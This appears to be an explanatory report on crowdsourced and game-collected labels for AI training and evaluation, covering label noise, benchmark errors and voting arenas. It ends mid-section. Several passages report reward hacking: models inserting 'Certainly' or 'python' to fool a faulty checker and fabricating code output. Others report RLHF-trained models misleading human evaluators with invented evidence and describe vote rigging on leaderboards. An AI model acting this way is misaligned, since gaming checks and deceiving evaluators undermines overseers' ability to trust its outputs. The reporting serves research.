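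In *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) had Mechanical Turk workers with minimal training label blood-cell images in one experiment and skilled DiagnosUs users do so in another. The two groups differed in experience as well as in how they were rewarded, so a difference in accuracy between them would not isolate the effect of playing.

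### Keeping disagreement as information

Combining answers into a single label discards information about how people disagreed. Yu and colleagues therefore release all the judgements from *Phrase Detectives* along with the combined labels. One of their examples is the instruction "Hook up the engine to the boxcar and send it to Avon", where "it" could mean either vehicle. If 12 players choose the boxcar and eight choose the engine, a single label would not show that both readings are reasonable.

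The same split could also arise if eight players were careless. To tell the difference, an operator can look at how the most accurate players answered, or at whether the players who checked the answers accepted both readings. If careful players are divided too, the phrase is probably ambiguous. For their own test documents, Yu and colleagues had experts mark ambiguous phrases explicitly.

An operator can also use disagreement among players to decide where experts are needed. When at least 80 percent of the players in the lung study agreed on a clip, their label matched the panel's 96 percent of the time. Duggan and colleagues suggest accepting such labels and sending the rest to experts. This would save a lot of expert time, but it would not catch mistakes that nearly all players make.

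Players can also report how sure they are. Epping and colleagues asked people for the probability that an image showed a blast cell, an immature blood cell that can be a sign of leukaemia. Many people are too confident or not confident enough, so the researchers used images with known answers to correct each person's probabilities. If *p* is the stated probability and *f* the corrected one,

ln(*f* / (1 − *f*)) = *α* ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + *β*.

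The number *α* corrects for overconfidence or underconfidence, and *β* corrects for a tendency to favour one answer. With a *β* of 0, an *α* of 0.5 lowers an overconfident person's stated 80 percent to 67 percent, while an *α* of 2 raises an underconfident person's 80 percent to 94 percent.

To have a clear ground truth, Epping and colleagues used only images that three experts had classified the same way. This left out the cells that the experts disagreed about, so a player's accuracy may be higher than it would be on an unselected set of images from a hospital.

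## How many wrong labels training can absorb

Some labels will still be wrong after an operator combines several players' answers. In the lung study, about one in eight combined labels differed from the expert panel's. A model can still learn the correct pattern from such labels if the errors are random, but not if many of them are wrong in the same way.

### Random errors weaken the lesson

Suppose a program is learning to tell woodcock from snipe. Half of its pictures show birds among trees and half in the open. When every label is correct, 60 percent of the birds among trees are labeled woodcock, compared with 40 percent of those in the open. If players mislabel a random 10 percent of the pictures, these figures become 58 and 42 percent. The program still learns that woodcock are more likely among trees, but the difference has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 16.

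Flipping labels at random at a rate *η* multiplies any such difference by 1 − 2*η*. The chance variation in the counts stays about the same, so the program needs 1/(1 − 2*η*)² times as many labels to detect the smaller difference equally reliably. Each label is therefore worth about (1 − 2*η*)² of a correct one.

| Labels flipped | Difference left | Value of each label | Labels needed to match 1,000 correct ones |
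|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 points | 100% | 1,000 |
| 10% | 16 points | 64% | about 1,560 |
| 20% | 12 points | 36% | about 2,780 |
| 30% | 8 points | 16% | 6,250 |
| 40% | 4 points | 4% | 25,000 |
| 50% | none | 0% | no number is enough |

The rule assumes that players make mistakes independently, equally often in both directions, and equally often on all kinds of pictures. It also assumes that each clue is only weakly related to the answer. If a clue predicts the correct label 95 percent of the time, flipping 10 percent of the labels removes about three-quarters of the information about how reliable the clue is, compared with about a third for a weak clue. But a program needs few examples to learn such a strong clue, so the loss usually matters little. The rule also doesn't account for the fact that large models can memorise individual wrong labels.

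Now suppose that players label all the birds among trees correctly but call every woodcock in the open a snipe, which makes 20 percent of all labels wrong. The program learns that woodcock never appear in the open, and more labels from the same players only increase its confidence in this error. If the same share of labels were flipped at random instead, the program would eventually learn the right difference between the two settings.

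### More items or more answers per item

An operator with a fixed number of answers can use them to label many items once each or fewer items several times each. Suppose the operator can get 3,000 answers to yes/no questions, players are right 80 percent of the time, their errors are random, and there are plenty of items to label.

| Use of the 3,000 answers | Labels obtained | Labels that are right | Worth in correct labels |
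|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per item | 3,000 | 80.0% | 1,080 |
| Two answers, keeping only matches | 1,020 | 94.1% | 794 |
| Three answers, majority vote | 1,000 | 89.6% | 627 |
| Five answers, majority vote | 600 | 94.2% | 469 |

Collecting one answer per item produces the most useful training set, even though its labels are the least accurate. Output agreement, which keeps only matching answers, produces the second most useful set.

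The result depends on new items being cheap. If obtaining an item costs more than about 1.7 times as much as an answer, three answers per item are better than one. A medical scan can easily cost that much, while a photograph from the web costs almost nothing. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) also concludes, from theory and experiments, that labelling many examples once is better, but only when examples are cheap and the workers' quality is above a threshold.

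Novotney and Callison-Burch, in *Cheap, Fast and Good Enough* (2010), tested low-cost transcripts as training data for speech recognition. They paid Mechanical Turk workers about $5 per hour of recorded telephone conversation, compared with the $150 a large professional project had paid. The workers' transcripts differed from professional ones on 23 percent of words, though some differences were harmless, such as "geez" for "jeez". Training a recogniser on 20 hours of these transcripts, instead of professional transcripts of the same recordings, raised the share of words it got wrong on a separate test by only 2.5 points, from 39.5 to 42.0 percent.

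The researchers then compared two ways of using 60 hours' worth of transcription. One recogniser learned from 20 hours of speech that workers had transcribed three times. The researchers used the professional version to pick the best transcript each time, which no operator could do in practice. This cut disagreement to 13 percent, and the recogniser got 40.9 percent of words wrong. The other recogniser learned from 60 hours of speech that workers had transcribed once. Disagreement was 24 percent, but the recogniser got only 37.6 percent of words wrong, so more varied speech helped more than more accurate transcripts.

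Some repetition is still useful for finding careless workers. Novotney and Callison-Burch estimated each worker's error rate by comparing their transcripts with other workers' transcripts. After about 15 short clips, the estimate was within 5 or 6 points of the professional assessment for three out of four workers. An operator could therefore repeat a small part of the work and spend the rest of the budget on new items.

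Later results mostly agree. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) predicts how a panel of labellers will vote. In its simulation, spreading a fixed budget across more items beat concentrating it on fewer in all 15 cases, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. On three datasets, the first additional vote on an item improved predictions about 2.6 to 3.1 times as much as the second. In *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023), which covers object detection, repeated labels were worthwhile only with training methods designed to learn from several annotators.

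*Phrase Detectives* is an exception, since adding the documents that players had not finished lowered the program's score. Extra items can do harm if their labels are much worse than the rest and the program gives all labels equal weight.

### Wrong labels in preference comparisons

Developers often train chatbots on preference comparisons with a method called direct preference optimisation. It makes the model more likely to produce the preferred text in each pair and less likely to produce the other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a correction for labels that people have flipped at random at a known rate *ε*:

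corrected loss = [(1 − *ε*) *L*(preferred, rejected) − *ε* *L*(rejected, preferred)] / (1 − 2*ε*),

where the loss *L* is the quantity that training reduces, and the second *L* treats the rejected text as the preferred one. Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on correct labels. It does not restore the lost information, because dividing by a small number also magnifies chance variation. The guide puts most real annotation noise at 5 to 20 percent. By the rule above, a comparison at those rates keeps between 81 and 36 percent of its value.

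The correction fails if the errors follow a pattern. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) takes human preferences between chatbot responses and compares the effect of flipping labels at random with that of flipping them based on the lengths of the two responses. When 20 percent or more of the labels were flipped based on length, a method designed to withstand noise did worse than ordinary direct preference optimisation. The performance of another method, which gives suspicious pairs less weight, declined more gradually. A labeller who saves time by picking the longer text would create this kind of error.

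*RE-PO* (2025) describes a probable wrong label in a widely used dataset. The prompt asked for only a number between 1 and 14. The response marked as preferred began with the right number but continued with a long series of unrelated problems and solutions, many of them wrong. The paper's method estimated a 3.7 percent chance that the label was right.

Many developers train a reward model on the comparisons and then train the chatbot to score well with it. Errors can grow in the second step. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) explains that reward models tend to memorise wrong preferences, which the chatbot then learns to exploit. An image classifier trained on players' mistakes repeats them only on similar pictures, but a chatbot trained against a reward model that overrates length can make every answer longer.

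However, a minority preference may reflect a real difference in taste rather than an error. If 30 percent of careful players find the second joke funnier, a correction that treats their answers as flipped labels removes that difference from the data.

### Wrong answers in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts each problem several times. A checker rewards the attempts that pass, for example because the final answer matches an answer key or the program passes its tests. Training then makes the rewarded attempts more likely. If the key has a wrong label, the checker rejects correct answers to that problem and rewards the one wrong answer that matches the label.

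Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of such errors. If a checker randomly accepts a share FP of wrong attempts and rejects a share FN of correct ones, the useful signal shrinks by a factor of

*J* = 1 − FP − FN.

When both rates equal *η*, *J* is again 1 − 2*η*. If *J* is negative, the checker rewards wrong attempts more often than correct ones, and training makes the model worse.

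Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about how much error training can tolerate. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short programming problems. For a random share of the problems, they reversed the test results for all of the model's attempts. Performance stayed within 1 point of normal training when the share was 20 percent or less, fell by about 2 points at 30 percent, and dropped substantially at 40 percent. The uncertainty is larger than the 1- and 2-point differences. At 20 percent, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

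Zhu and Kang (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Earlier researchers had trained a mathematics model on problems whose reference answers were supposedly all wrong, and had found little harm. Zhu and Kang checked those answers and removed the 16.4 percent that were correct. Training on the rest left the model about 9 points less accurate on a standard test than training on correct answers. The loss was 1.5 points when 10 percent of the answers were wrong, and it grew steadily as that share rose.

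Zhu and Kang also studied mistakes that people had made. They took 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found and corrected faults in 372 of them. Five large models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 percent less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. That is a modest loss given that 62 percent of the examples were faulty, so "destructive" is a strong word for it. Still, a developer who could fix 600 examples by hand would gain a lot from it.

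Gupta and Joshi attribute the conflict to the type of error. Plesner and colleagues made a new choice of which problems' rewards to reverse each time the model returned to them, so a problem with a wrong reward in one round usually had the right one in the next. An error in an answer key, by contrast, is repeated every round. The wrong answers in Zhu and Kang's keys were also ones the model itself had produced, so it already tended to give them and easily earned rewards for them. Wrong labels from players also stay the same from round to round, and they may match the model's own mistakes if players and models share misconceptions.

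A wrong answer key does less harm when the model seldom gives the same wrong answer. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model's most common answer to each problem served as the key. Only 37 percent of these keys were correct at the start, but 92 percent of the rewards were correct, because most wrong attempts did not match the wrong key. This may help explain a result in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), where some models kept improving at mathematics and science with up to 70 percent of labels corrupted. Other combinations of model and subject got worse with 50 percent corrupted. If 70 percent of yes/no labels were flipped, a model would learn to give the wrong answer.

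Most of this evidence comes from Qwen, a family of models made by Alibaba. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used a version of Qwen. One Qwen mathematics model gained 21.4 points on a common test when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Given the first 60 percent of each problem in that test, the same model could reproduce the rest for more than half of them, so it had probably seen the test before. Other model families gained little from random rewards or got worse. A tolerance for wrong labels measured on Qwen may therefore not apply to other models.

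### Errors that a model can exploit

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added faults to the checker. Before training, the models got 20.6 and 16.2 percent of the sums right.

| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B after training | OLMo3-7B after training |
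|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The models could add the word "Certainly" without disrupting a correct calculation, so they added it and mostly kept calculating. They stopped improving because nearly every attempt now earned a reward. To use the word "python", the models wrote code and made up its output, so training reinforced a habit that ruined their answers. When the checker accepted "python" only half the time, the models did not learn to use the word to earn rewards, and training went almost normally.

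The overall error rate was a poor predictor of how much the errors harmed training. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results, probably because it pushed the models towards consistently high or low answers.

Where training had stalled, Egashira and colleagues mostly restored progress by using a correct checker every tenth step. They needed it every second step to prevent the collapse caused by "python". A developer could similarly add occasional expert labels to a larger number of player labels.

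Systematic errors are less dangerous if the model cannot exploit them. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, faulty program tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed. A model cannot exploit players' errors if no feature of an answer reliably triggers them. If players shared a preference for confident or long answers, however, the model could easily exploit it.

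### Models trained on data from games

For *Gamified crowd-sourcing of high-quality data for visual fine-tuning* (2024), Yadav, Tomar and colleagues built a game in which players try to catch an AI model making mistakes about pictures. A player sees a picture, asks the model a question and marks its reply as correct or wrong. Marking a reply as wrong ends the turn, and players have at most 120 seconds for each of the ten pictures in a session. The game attracted more than 50,000 players within weeks on the messaging service Telegram, helped by cash prizes and promised cryptocurrency rewards.

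Five of the ten pictures are simple ones that the model handles well. For these, the game sometimes secretly makes the model give a slightly wrong reply, and players earn 20 points for each wrong reply they catch. They score nothing on the other five, which supply the useful questions. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that players who learned to recognise the simple pictures could enter nonsense for the rest, but they saw no sign of this when they checked samples by hand.

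The researchers selected 3,683 questions that the model had probably answered wrongly. Trained staff wrote the correct answers, and a language model then edited them. The researchers trained MiniCPM-Llama3-V-2.5, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 2,683 of the questions and kept the other 1,000 for testing. GPT-4 graded the answers from 0 to 1.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
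| MiniCPM-Llama3-V-2.5 | 0.147 | 0.477 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.169 | 0.285 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.207 | 0.250 |

(Elsewhere in the paper, MiniCPM's final score is 0.447.)

Yadav and colleagues compared each model with itself before training. They did not train a copy on the same number of ordinary questions, so they cannot show that the players' questions were especially useful. The same staff supplied the training and test answers, so part of the gain may come from learning how those people phrase an answer. On ten outside tests, MiniCPM improved on six and got worse on four, mostly by small amounts. The smaller Qwen model improved on nine and the larger one on seven. The experiment also provides little evidence about the accuracy of player labels, since players found the questions but staff supplied the answers.

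*Dia-Lingle* collects dialect sentences, which are scarce in written form. Players rewrite a standard sentence in their own dialect, and a program guesses where they come from and shows the region on a map. Sun, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2025) report that the program scored 0.878 out of 1 for Swiss German and 0.446 for Japanese, but they had trained it on existing collections, not on sentences from players. To evaluate the game, they asked 18 people to rate how easy it was to use.

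The *Phrase Detectives* researchers trained a program on players' labels, but they compared different selections of those labels with one another. To measure what a developer loses by using players instead of experts, researchers would have to train the same model twice on the same items, once with each group's labels, and test both versions against a separate set of expert answers.

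## How many wrong labels an evaluation can absorb

Expert answers used to compare models trained on two different sets of labels would have to contain fewer errors than either set. Random errors in training labels partly cancel out because the model learns from many examples. In a test, each wrong label marks a correct answer as wrong and gives a point to any model that makes the same mistake as the labeller.

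### What a wrong label does to a score

Suppose a model is right on a share *a* of yes/no items, and a share *e* of the labels are wrong, independently of the model's own mistakes. The model scores a point when it and the label are both right or both wrong, so its measured accuracy is

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

| True accuracy | Score with 5% wrong labels | Share of apparent mistakes due to wrong labels |
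|---|---|---|
| 70% | 68.0% | 11% |
| 90% | 86.0% | 32% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 50% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 84% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 100% |

Errors of this kind do little harm to a ranking. The model with 99 percent accuracy still scores above the one with 95 percent, and the gap shrinks only from 4 points to 3.6. If both models answer the same items, a developer needs about 23 percent more items to detect the smaller gap as reliably as the original one.

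The harm is greater when the developer wants to know how good a model is or what it still gets wrong. The model with 99 percent accuracy makes one mistake in 100 but appears to make about six, most of which are errors in the answer key. If label errors are to make up less than a tenth of a model's apparent mistakes, the key can have about 1.2 percent wrong labels for a model that is 90 percent accurate and about 0.1 percent for one that is 99 percent accurate. The malaria players' combined labels differed from an expert's on 1.2 percent of cells, so they would be just good enough to test the 90 percent model. The lung-scan players' labels would be far too inaccurate even for that, since they differed from the panel's on 12 percent of clips.

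A developer who knows the labels' error rate *e* can calculate the true accuracy from a score *m* as (*m* − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*), but the result is sensitive to small mistakes in *e*. A score of 94.1 percent implies a true accuracy of 97.9 percent if 4 percent of the labels are wrong, and slightly more than 100 percent if 6 percent are.

Rankings become unreliable when models have learned the labellers' mistakes. If 5 percent of the labels are wrong, a model that repeats every mistake can score 100 percent, while a perfect model scores 95. A model that repeats only some of the mistakes can still outrank a more accurate one. Suppose model A is right on 98 percent of the correctly labelled items and repeats 10 percent of the labellers' mistakes, while model B is right on 96 percent and repeats 60 percent, and both are right on the other mislabelled items. A is right on 97.6 percent of all items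 and B on 93.2 percent, but A scores 93.6 percent and B scores 94.2.

### Audits of well-known tests

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten widely used test sets for wrong labels. A program flagged items whose labels were unlikely according to a trained model's predictions. Five Mechanical Turk workers then checked each flagged item, or a sample of the flagged items in the largest sets. On average, at least 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong, ranging from 0.15 percent for handwritten digits to 10 percent for doodles.

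For ImageNet, a standard test of naming the object in a photograph, the estimated share of wrong labels was about 6 percent. Experts then checked a sample that included images the program had not flagged, and the estimate rose to nearly 20 percent. Much of the increase came from pictures that fit two labels equally well. Without those pictures, the experts' figures imply that roughly 9 percent of the labels were wrong.

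Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 image models. But on the 1,428 images for which people had agreed on a different label, the order nearly reversed. NASNet, a large model, fell from first to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at learning the labellers' habits, including their mistakes. The way corrections were selected may also explain part of the reversal. A correction counted only if people agreed with the label suggested by the program that flagged possible errors, and that program relied on ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-18. ResNet-50 came second in the corrected ranking.

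RVL-CDIP, a benchmark for sorting scanned documents by type, is a plainer case of learned mistakes. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, an audit from October 2026, estimates that 10.5 percent of the benchmark's labels are wrong. If wrong labels are equally common in the test portion, a flawless model would score about 89.5 percent, and a model that scores 98.8 percent must repeat at least 89 percent of the wrong labels. That model could have learned many of them from the training pages, since about 35 percent of the test pages have a near-duplicate there.

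Tests of language models have similar faults. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) uses a method from educational testing that estimates each item's difficulty along with each test taker's ability. Of the items it flagged, 81 percent were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3 percent of the others. Some errors came from earlier datasets whose labels were copied unchanged. One leading reward model agreed with the wrong labels 78 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for its peers. Land considers this consistent with the model having been trained on the test items, or with its developers having tuned it too closely to the test.

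*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) flagged 450 of the 8,552 test pairs in HH-RLHF, a public collection of human choices between chatbot replies. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro classified the human label as wrong in 191 of them. Removing those pairs raised one model's measured accuracy from 68.5 to 69.2 percent. But using an AI model to decide which human labels are wrong may bias the cleaned test toward models that make similar choices.

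Corrections matter more when models' scores are close. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) examined five tests of programming and data analysis and found that removing faulty tasks changed models' ranks. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) reports that corrections also changed the ranking of methods for turning questions into database queries.

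Checking only the items that models fail saves a lot of work, but it finds only the wrong labels that differ from the models' answers. In RVL-CDIP, an auditor who checked only the failures of a model scoring 98.8 percent would find at most about a tenth of the wrong labels. Checking a random sample of all the items avoids this problem.

### Why hard tests collect wrong labels

When models come close to a perfect score on a test, developers often build a harder one from the items that models still fail. This risks filling the new test with mislabeled items. As the table above shows, if 5 percent of the labels are wrong and a model is 99 percent accurate, 84 percent of the answers marked wrong are correct.

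Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on ImageNet by comparing the original labels with a newer set that people had made from scratch. By the newer labels, 11.1 percent of the original ones were wrong. The share rose to 28 percent among images that a single common model got wrong, and to 61 percent among the 1,892 images that all 66 models in one group got wrong. Only 11 percent of those 1,892 images were the kind a hard test should contain, correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no model could name.

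Published tests have the same problem to varying degrees. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that one model failed to recognise in any of 324 zoomed views, and 32 percent of those taken from ImageNet have no correct label. Scoring models on corrected labels changed the rankings of the ten best by up to two places. But in ImageNet-A, which also consists of images that a model failed to recognise, Guo found that about 10 percent of the labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet. After the model had filtered those images, people selected the clear ones that showed a single object. The model also had to choose among only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which weakens the effect.

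### Tests that players write

Some games ask players to write questions that a model will get wrong. If the operator kept only the questions that seemed to succeed, the game would collect wrong labels in the same way. If players gave the wrong answer to 5 percent of their own questions and the model was right 90 percent of the time, the player would be wrong on 32 percent of the questions that seemed to beat the model. Questions need more checking as models improve. Yadav and colleagues' staff wrote the correct answers for their game, but other designers have left the checking to players.

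Talmor, Yoran and colleagues (2022) paid Mechanical Turk workers to play such a game for *CommonsenseQA 2.0*. A player saw two phrases, such as "playing card" and "is capable of", and wrote a yes/no question or a statement, for example that a playing card is capable of cutting soft cheese. A language model answered, and the player marked its answer as right or wrong. Beating the model earned 5 points, plus 4 for each of the two phrases used. A question the model got right earned 3 points.

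Other players then answered the question without knowing its author's answer. They could choose "true" or "false", say they did not know, or report the question as bad or sensitive. One in ten of the questions they checked was a known-answer item, drawn from 2,753 that the researchers had labelled. Players earned 2 points for each check and lost 1 for a wrong answer to a known-answer item.

Each question received only 2.3 checks on average, so a majority vote would often have depended on two people. Talmor and colleagues instead trained a small statistical model to choose the final label, using each checker's answer, accuracy on the known-answer items and number of questions checked. They discarded a question if the model classified it as bad or had low confidence in its label. Of the labels that passed, 92 percent were correct. The researchers also excluded workers who were inaccurate or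 whose questions often failed the check. Of the 144,682 questions that players wrote, 14,343 remained, at a cost of 17 cents each.

The penalties may have been too small to deter lying. A player who wrote a question lost 2 points if the final label contradicted their answer and 3 if the researchers discarded the question. Unless the game also took back the original points, a player who used both phrases and falsely claimed to have beaten the model would gain 13 points and later lose only 2 or 3, while an honest player would get 3. The rule that excluded unreliable workers was probably the stronger deterrent.

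Small changes in feedback also affected the questions. In the ten days after the game began showing players how often they beat the model, their success rate rose from 27 to 35 percent. When players began to get daily notices about their rejected questions, checkers agreed with their answers more often, but the questions became easier for models. Punishing players for disputed answers therefore gives them a reason to avoid difficult questions as well as bad ones.

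At release, the best model scored 70.2 percent without web search, and GPT-3 scored 52.9 percent. People scored 94.1 percent by majority vote and 90.3 percent individually. But the answer key came from the answers of similar people, so the human score partly measures agreement between players. If 8 percent of the final labels had been wrong, a perfect model would have scored 92 percent, which is below the human majority-vote score. The true share of wrong labels was probably lower because of the further rules.

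Models have improved since then. In *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (2024), Google's Gemini-Pro scored 71 to 75 percent on 300 of the questions, depending on question type. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues tested models on up to 1,000 questions from the training portion. Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run on a good home computer, scored 81 percent. If 8 percent of the labels were wrong at random, its true accuracy would be about 87 percent. Models may have seen some of the questions, which have been public for years. Much larger models would probably score higher. On the older CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, a 27-billion-parameter model scored 91 percent in *General Decision Models* (2026).

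*WinoGAViL* (Bitton, Bitton-Guetta and colleagues, 2022) used pictures instead of questions. One player, the spymaster, sees between five and twelve images, gives a one-word cue and marks the images that fit it. For "werewolf", these might be a puppy and a full moon. A model and three other players then try to pick the same images. Each one's score is the number of images that both they and the spymaster chose, divided by the number that either chose. Spymasters, who were also paid workers, earned a bonus only if the three players averaged at least 80 percent, and the bonus grew as the model did worse.

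The final test contains about 3,570 of the 5,982 puzzles, and people averaged at least 80 percent on each. Other hard tests end up with many wrong labels because they keep only the questions that a model fails. Bitton and colleagues avoided this filter by deliberately keeping puzzles that the model had solved. The selection rules for CommonsenseQA 2.0 didn't require the model to fail either.

People scored 90 to 92 percent on the test at release, and models scored 15 to 55 percent. Keeping only the puzzles that people solved well made this gap look larger. On all the puzzles, people had averaged 84 percent with five or six images and 80 percent with ten or twelve. The selection raised those figures to 92 and 90 percent, while the scores of the model used in the game stayed at 50 and 35 percent.

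The top model on Papers With Code 2's *Visual Reasoning on WinoGAViL*, a public list of results, is still one from 2022, which scored 52 percent on the larger puzzles. This is weak evidence about current models, since developers may have stopped submitting results.

### Voting arenas

In a voting arena, anyone can judge AI models for free, and no one checks their votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the best-known one, Chatbot Arena. A visitor writes a prompt and sees replies from two unnamed models side by side. They can continue the conversation before voting for either model, a tie or "both are bad". The models' names are shown only after the vote. The votes feed a public ranking that developers cite widely.

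It has much of the appeal of a game but lacks the checks described so far. Visitors write their own prompts, so the operator has no known answer to test them with, and a vote counts without a second visitor's agreement. Hiding the models' names prevents visitors from voting for a brand, unless they recognise a model by its replies.

Careless votes mostly narrow the gaps between models without changing their order. If people prefer model A to model B 60 percent of the time and a fifth of the voters choose at random, A still wins 58 percent of the votes. Close contests are more of a problem, because distinguishing a win rate of 50.5 percent from an even match takes nearly 40,000 votes between the two models. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing a few well-chosen votes could change which models came top, both on Chatbot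 Arena and on similar sites for images, web design and search. Removing the same number at random would seldom have that effect, but the result shows that the leading models are very close.

Voters' standards also change. Many models on the site are fixed versions, so any change in how people judge them has to come from the voters, their prompts or the competing models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* uses this to conclude that people have become more demanding. Rising standards need not distort a ranking of models that compete at the same time, but they make the share of "both are bad" votes a poor measure of progress from year to year.

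A shared taste for a certain style can change the order of the models, and more votes do not remove it. Chatbot Arena's operators published an analysis in August 2024 that tried to separate style from substance. One way to do this is to add a term for style to the Bradley–Terry model:

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = ln *s*(A) − ln *s*(B) + *βd*,

where *P* is the chance that a voter prefers A, *s* is a model's strength, *d* is the difference in, say, length, and *β* measures how much voters favour length. If two models are equally strong and *βd* is 0.2, the one with longer replies wins 55 percent of the votes. The corrected ranking compares their strengths without that advantage. But if some replies are longer because they contain more useful information, the correction takes away credit that the model deserved.

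Dishonest votes are a further risk, because an attacker who can tell which model wrote a reply can always vote for the same one. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) showed that a program could identify the model more than 95 percent of the time, and that roughly a thousand votes could change the ranking in an offline simulation without bot protection or other defences. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that a few hundred rigged votes could be enough to change the ranking, even though Chatbot Arena had collected about 1.7 million votes. That total is misleading because a new model may have only a few thousand votes of its own. If it has won half of 3,000, another 100 wins raise its win rate to 51.6 percent.

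In response, the operators worked with the simulation's researchers to add defences, which the researchers expect to make attacks much more expensive. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which is otherwise critical of the site, credits it with substantial efforts, including detecting malicious users, limiting votes from one internet address and using a recent version of reCAPTCHA. These measures make it harder to vote in bulk, but they do not show whether a genuine visitor read both replies.

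Developers can also gain an advantage when every vote is honest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that large companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Suppose a company enters ten equally good versions, each with a true win rate of 50 percent, and each receives 1,000 votes. By chance, the highest win rate among them will be about 52.4 percent on average. Discarding those votes and collecting new ones for the chosen version would remove the advantage.

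## When players cannot tell whether an answer is right

Players can check whether the word "dog" fits a picture, but they may be unable to check a mathematical proof, a piece of code or medical advice. A visitor to a voting arena who asks two models for a proof can vote without following either one. A player shown forty lines of code and a confident explanation may have only the explanation to go on. If a wrong answer looks right to most players, they will agree on it, and their agreement then measures how convincing the answer is.

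### Models that train on approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judged a model's answers before and after it was trained to win approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Thirty-five people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long story was right. They could see the story, the model's choice and its argument. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

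The training used stand-ins for human approval. For the story questions, the stand-ins were reward models built from Chatbot Arena votes or people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, the model received a reward if its code passed the two simplest tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
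| Stories, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' own accuracy hardly changed. In the second row, evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. Adding more evaluators would not have helped. If all wrong answers were equally convincing and people judged them independently, a majority of five would have approved 44 percent of the wrong answers in the first row before training and 84 percent afterwards.

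After training, the model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently, whereas the original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, which were usually few and simple. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the official ones.

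Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in this training. The reward models were never given the stories, so they could reward only how an argument sounded. The model in training was given just the opening of each story, which in about 87 percent of cases contained too little information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right. The original researchers replied that shortened texts and judges with limited information are realistic.

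Chandna and colleagues corrected the faults in one of the three set-ups and switched to a newer model. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the tests with people.

The 2024 experiment is therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary training misleads people. It is more relevant to a game whose players can't check what they rate, because the reward models couldn't check the answers either. A model trained on such players' labels is rewarded for being right only when right answers also sound better.

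### Flattery, length and confidence

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compares four versions of the same model. One was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, two were instructed to flatter the user to different degrees, and the baseline had no special instructions. In an automated test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version was right 81.9 percent of the time, the baseline 59.6 percent and the most flattering version 8.7 percent.

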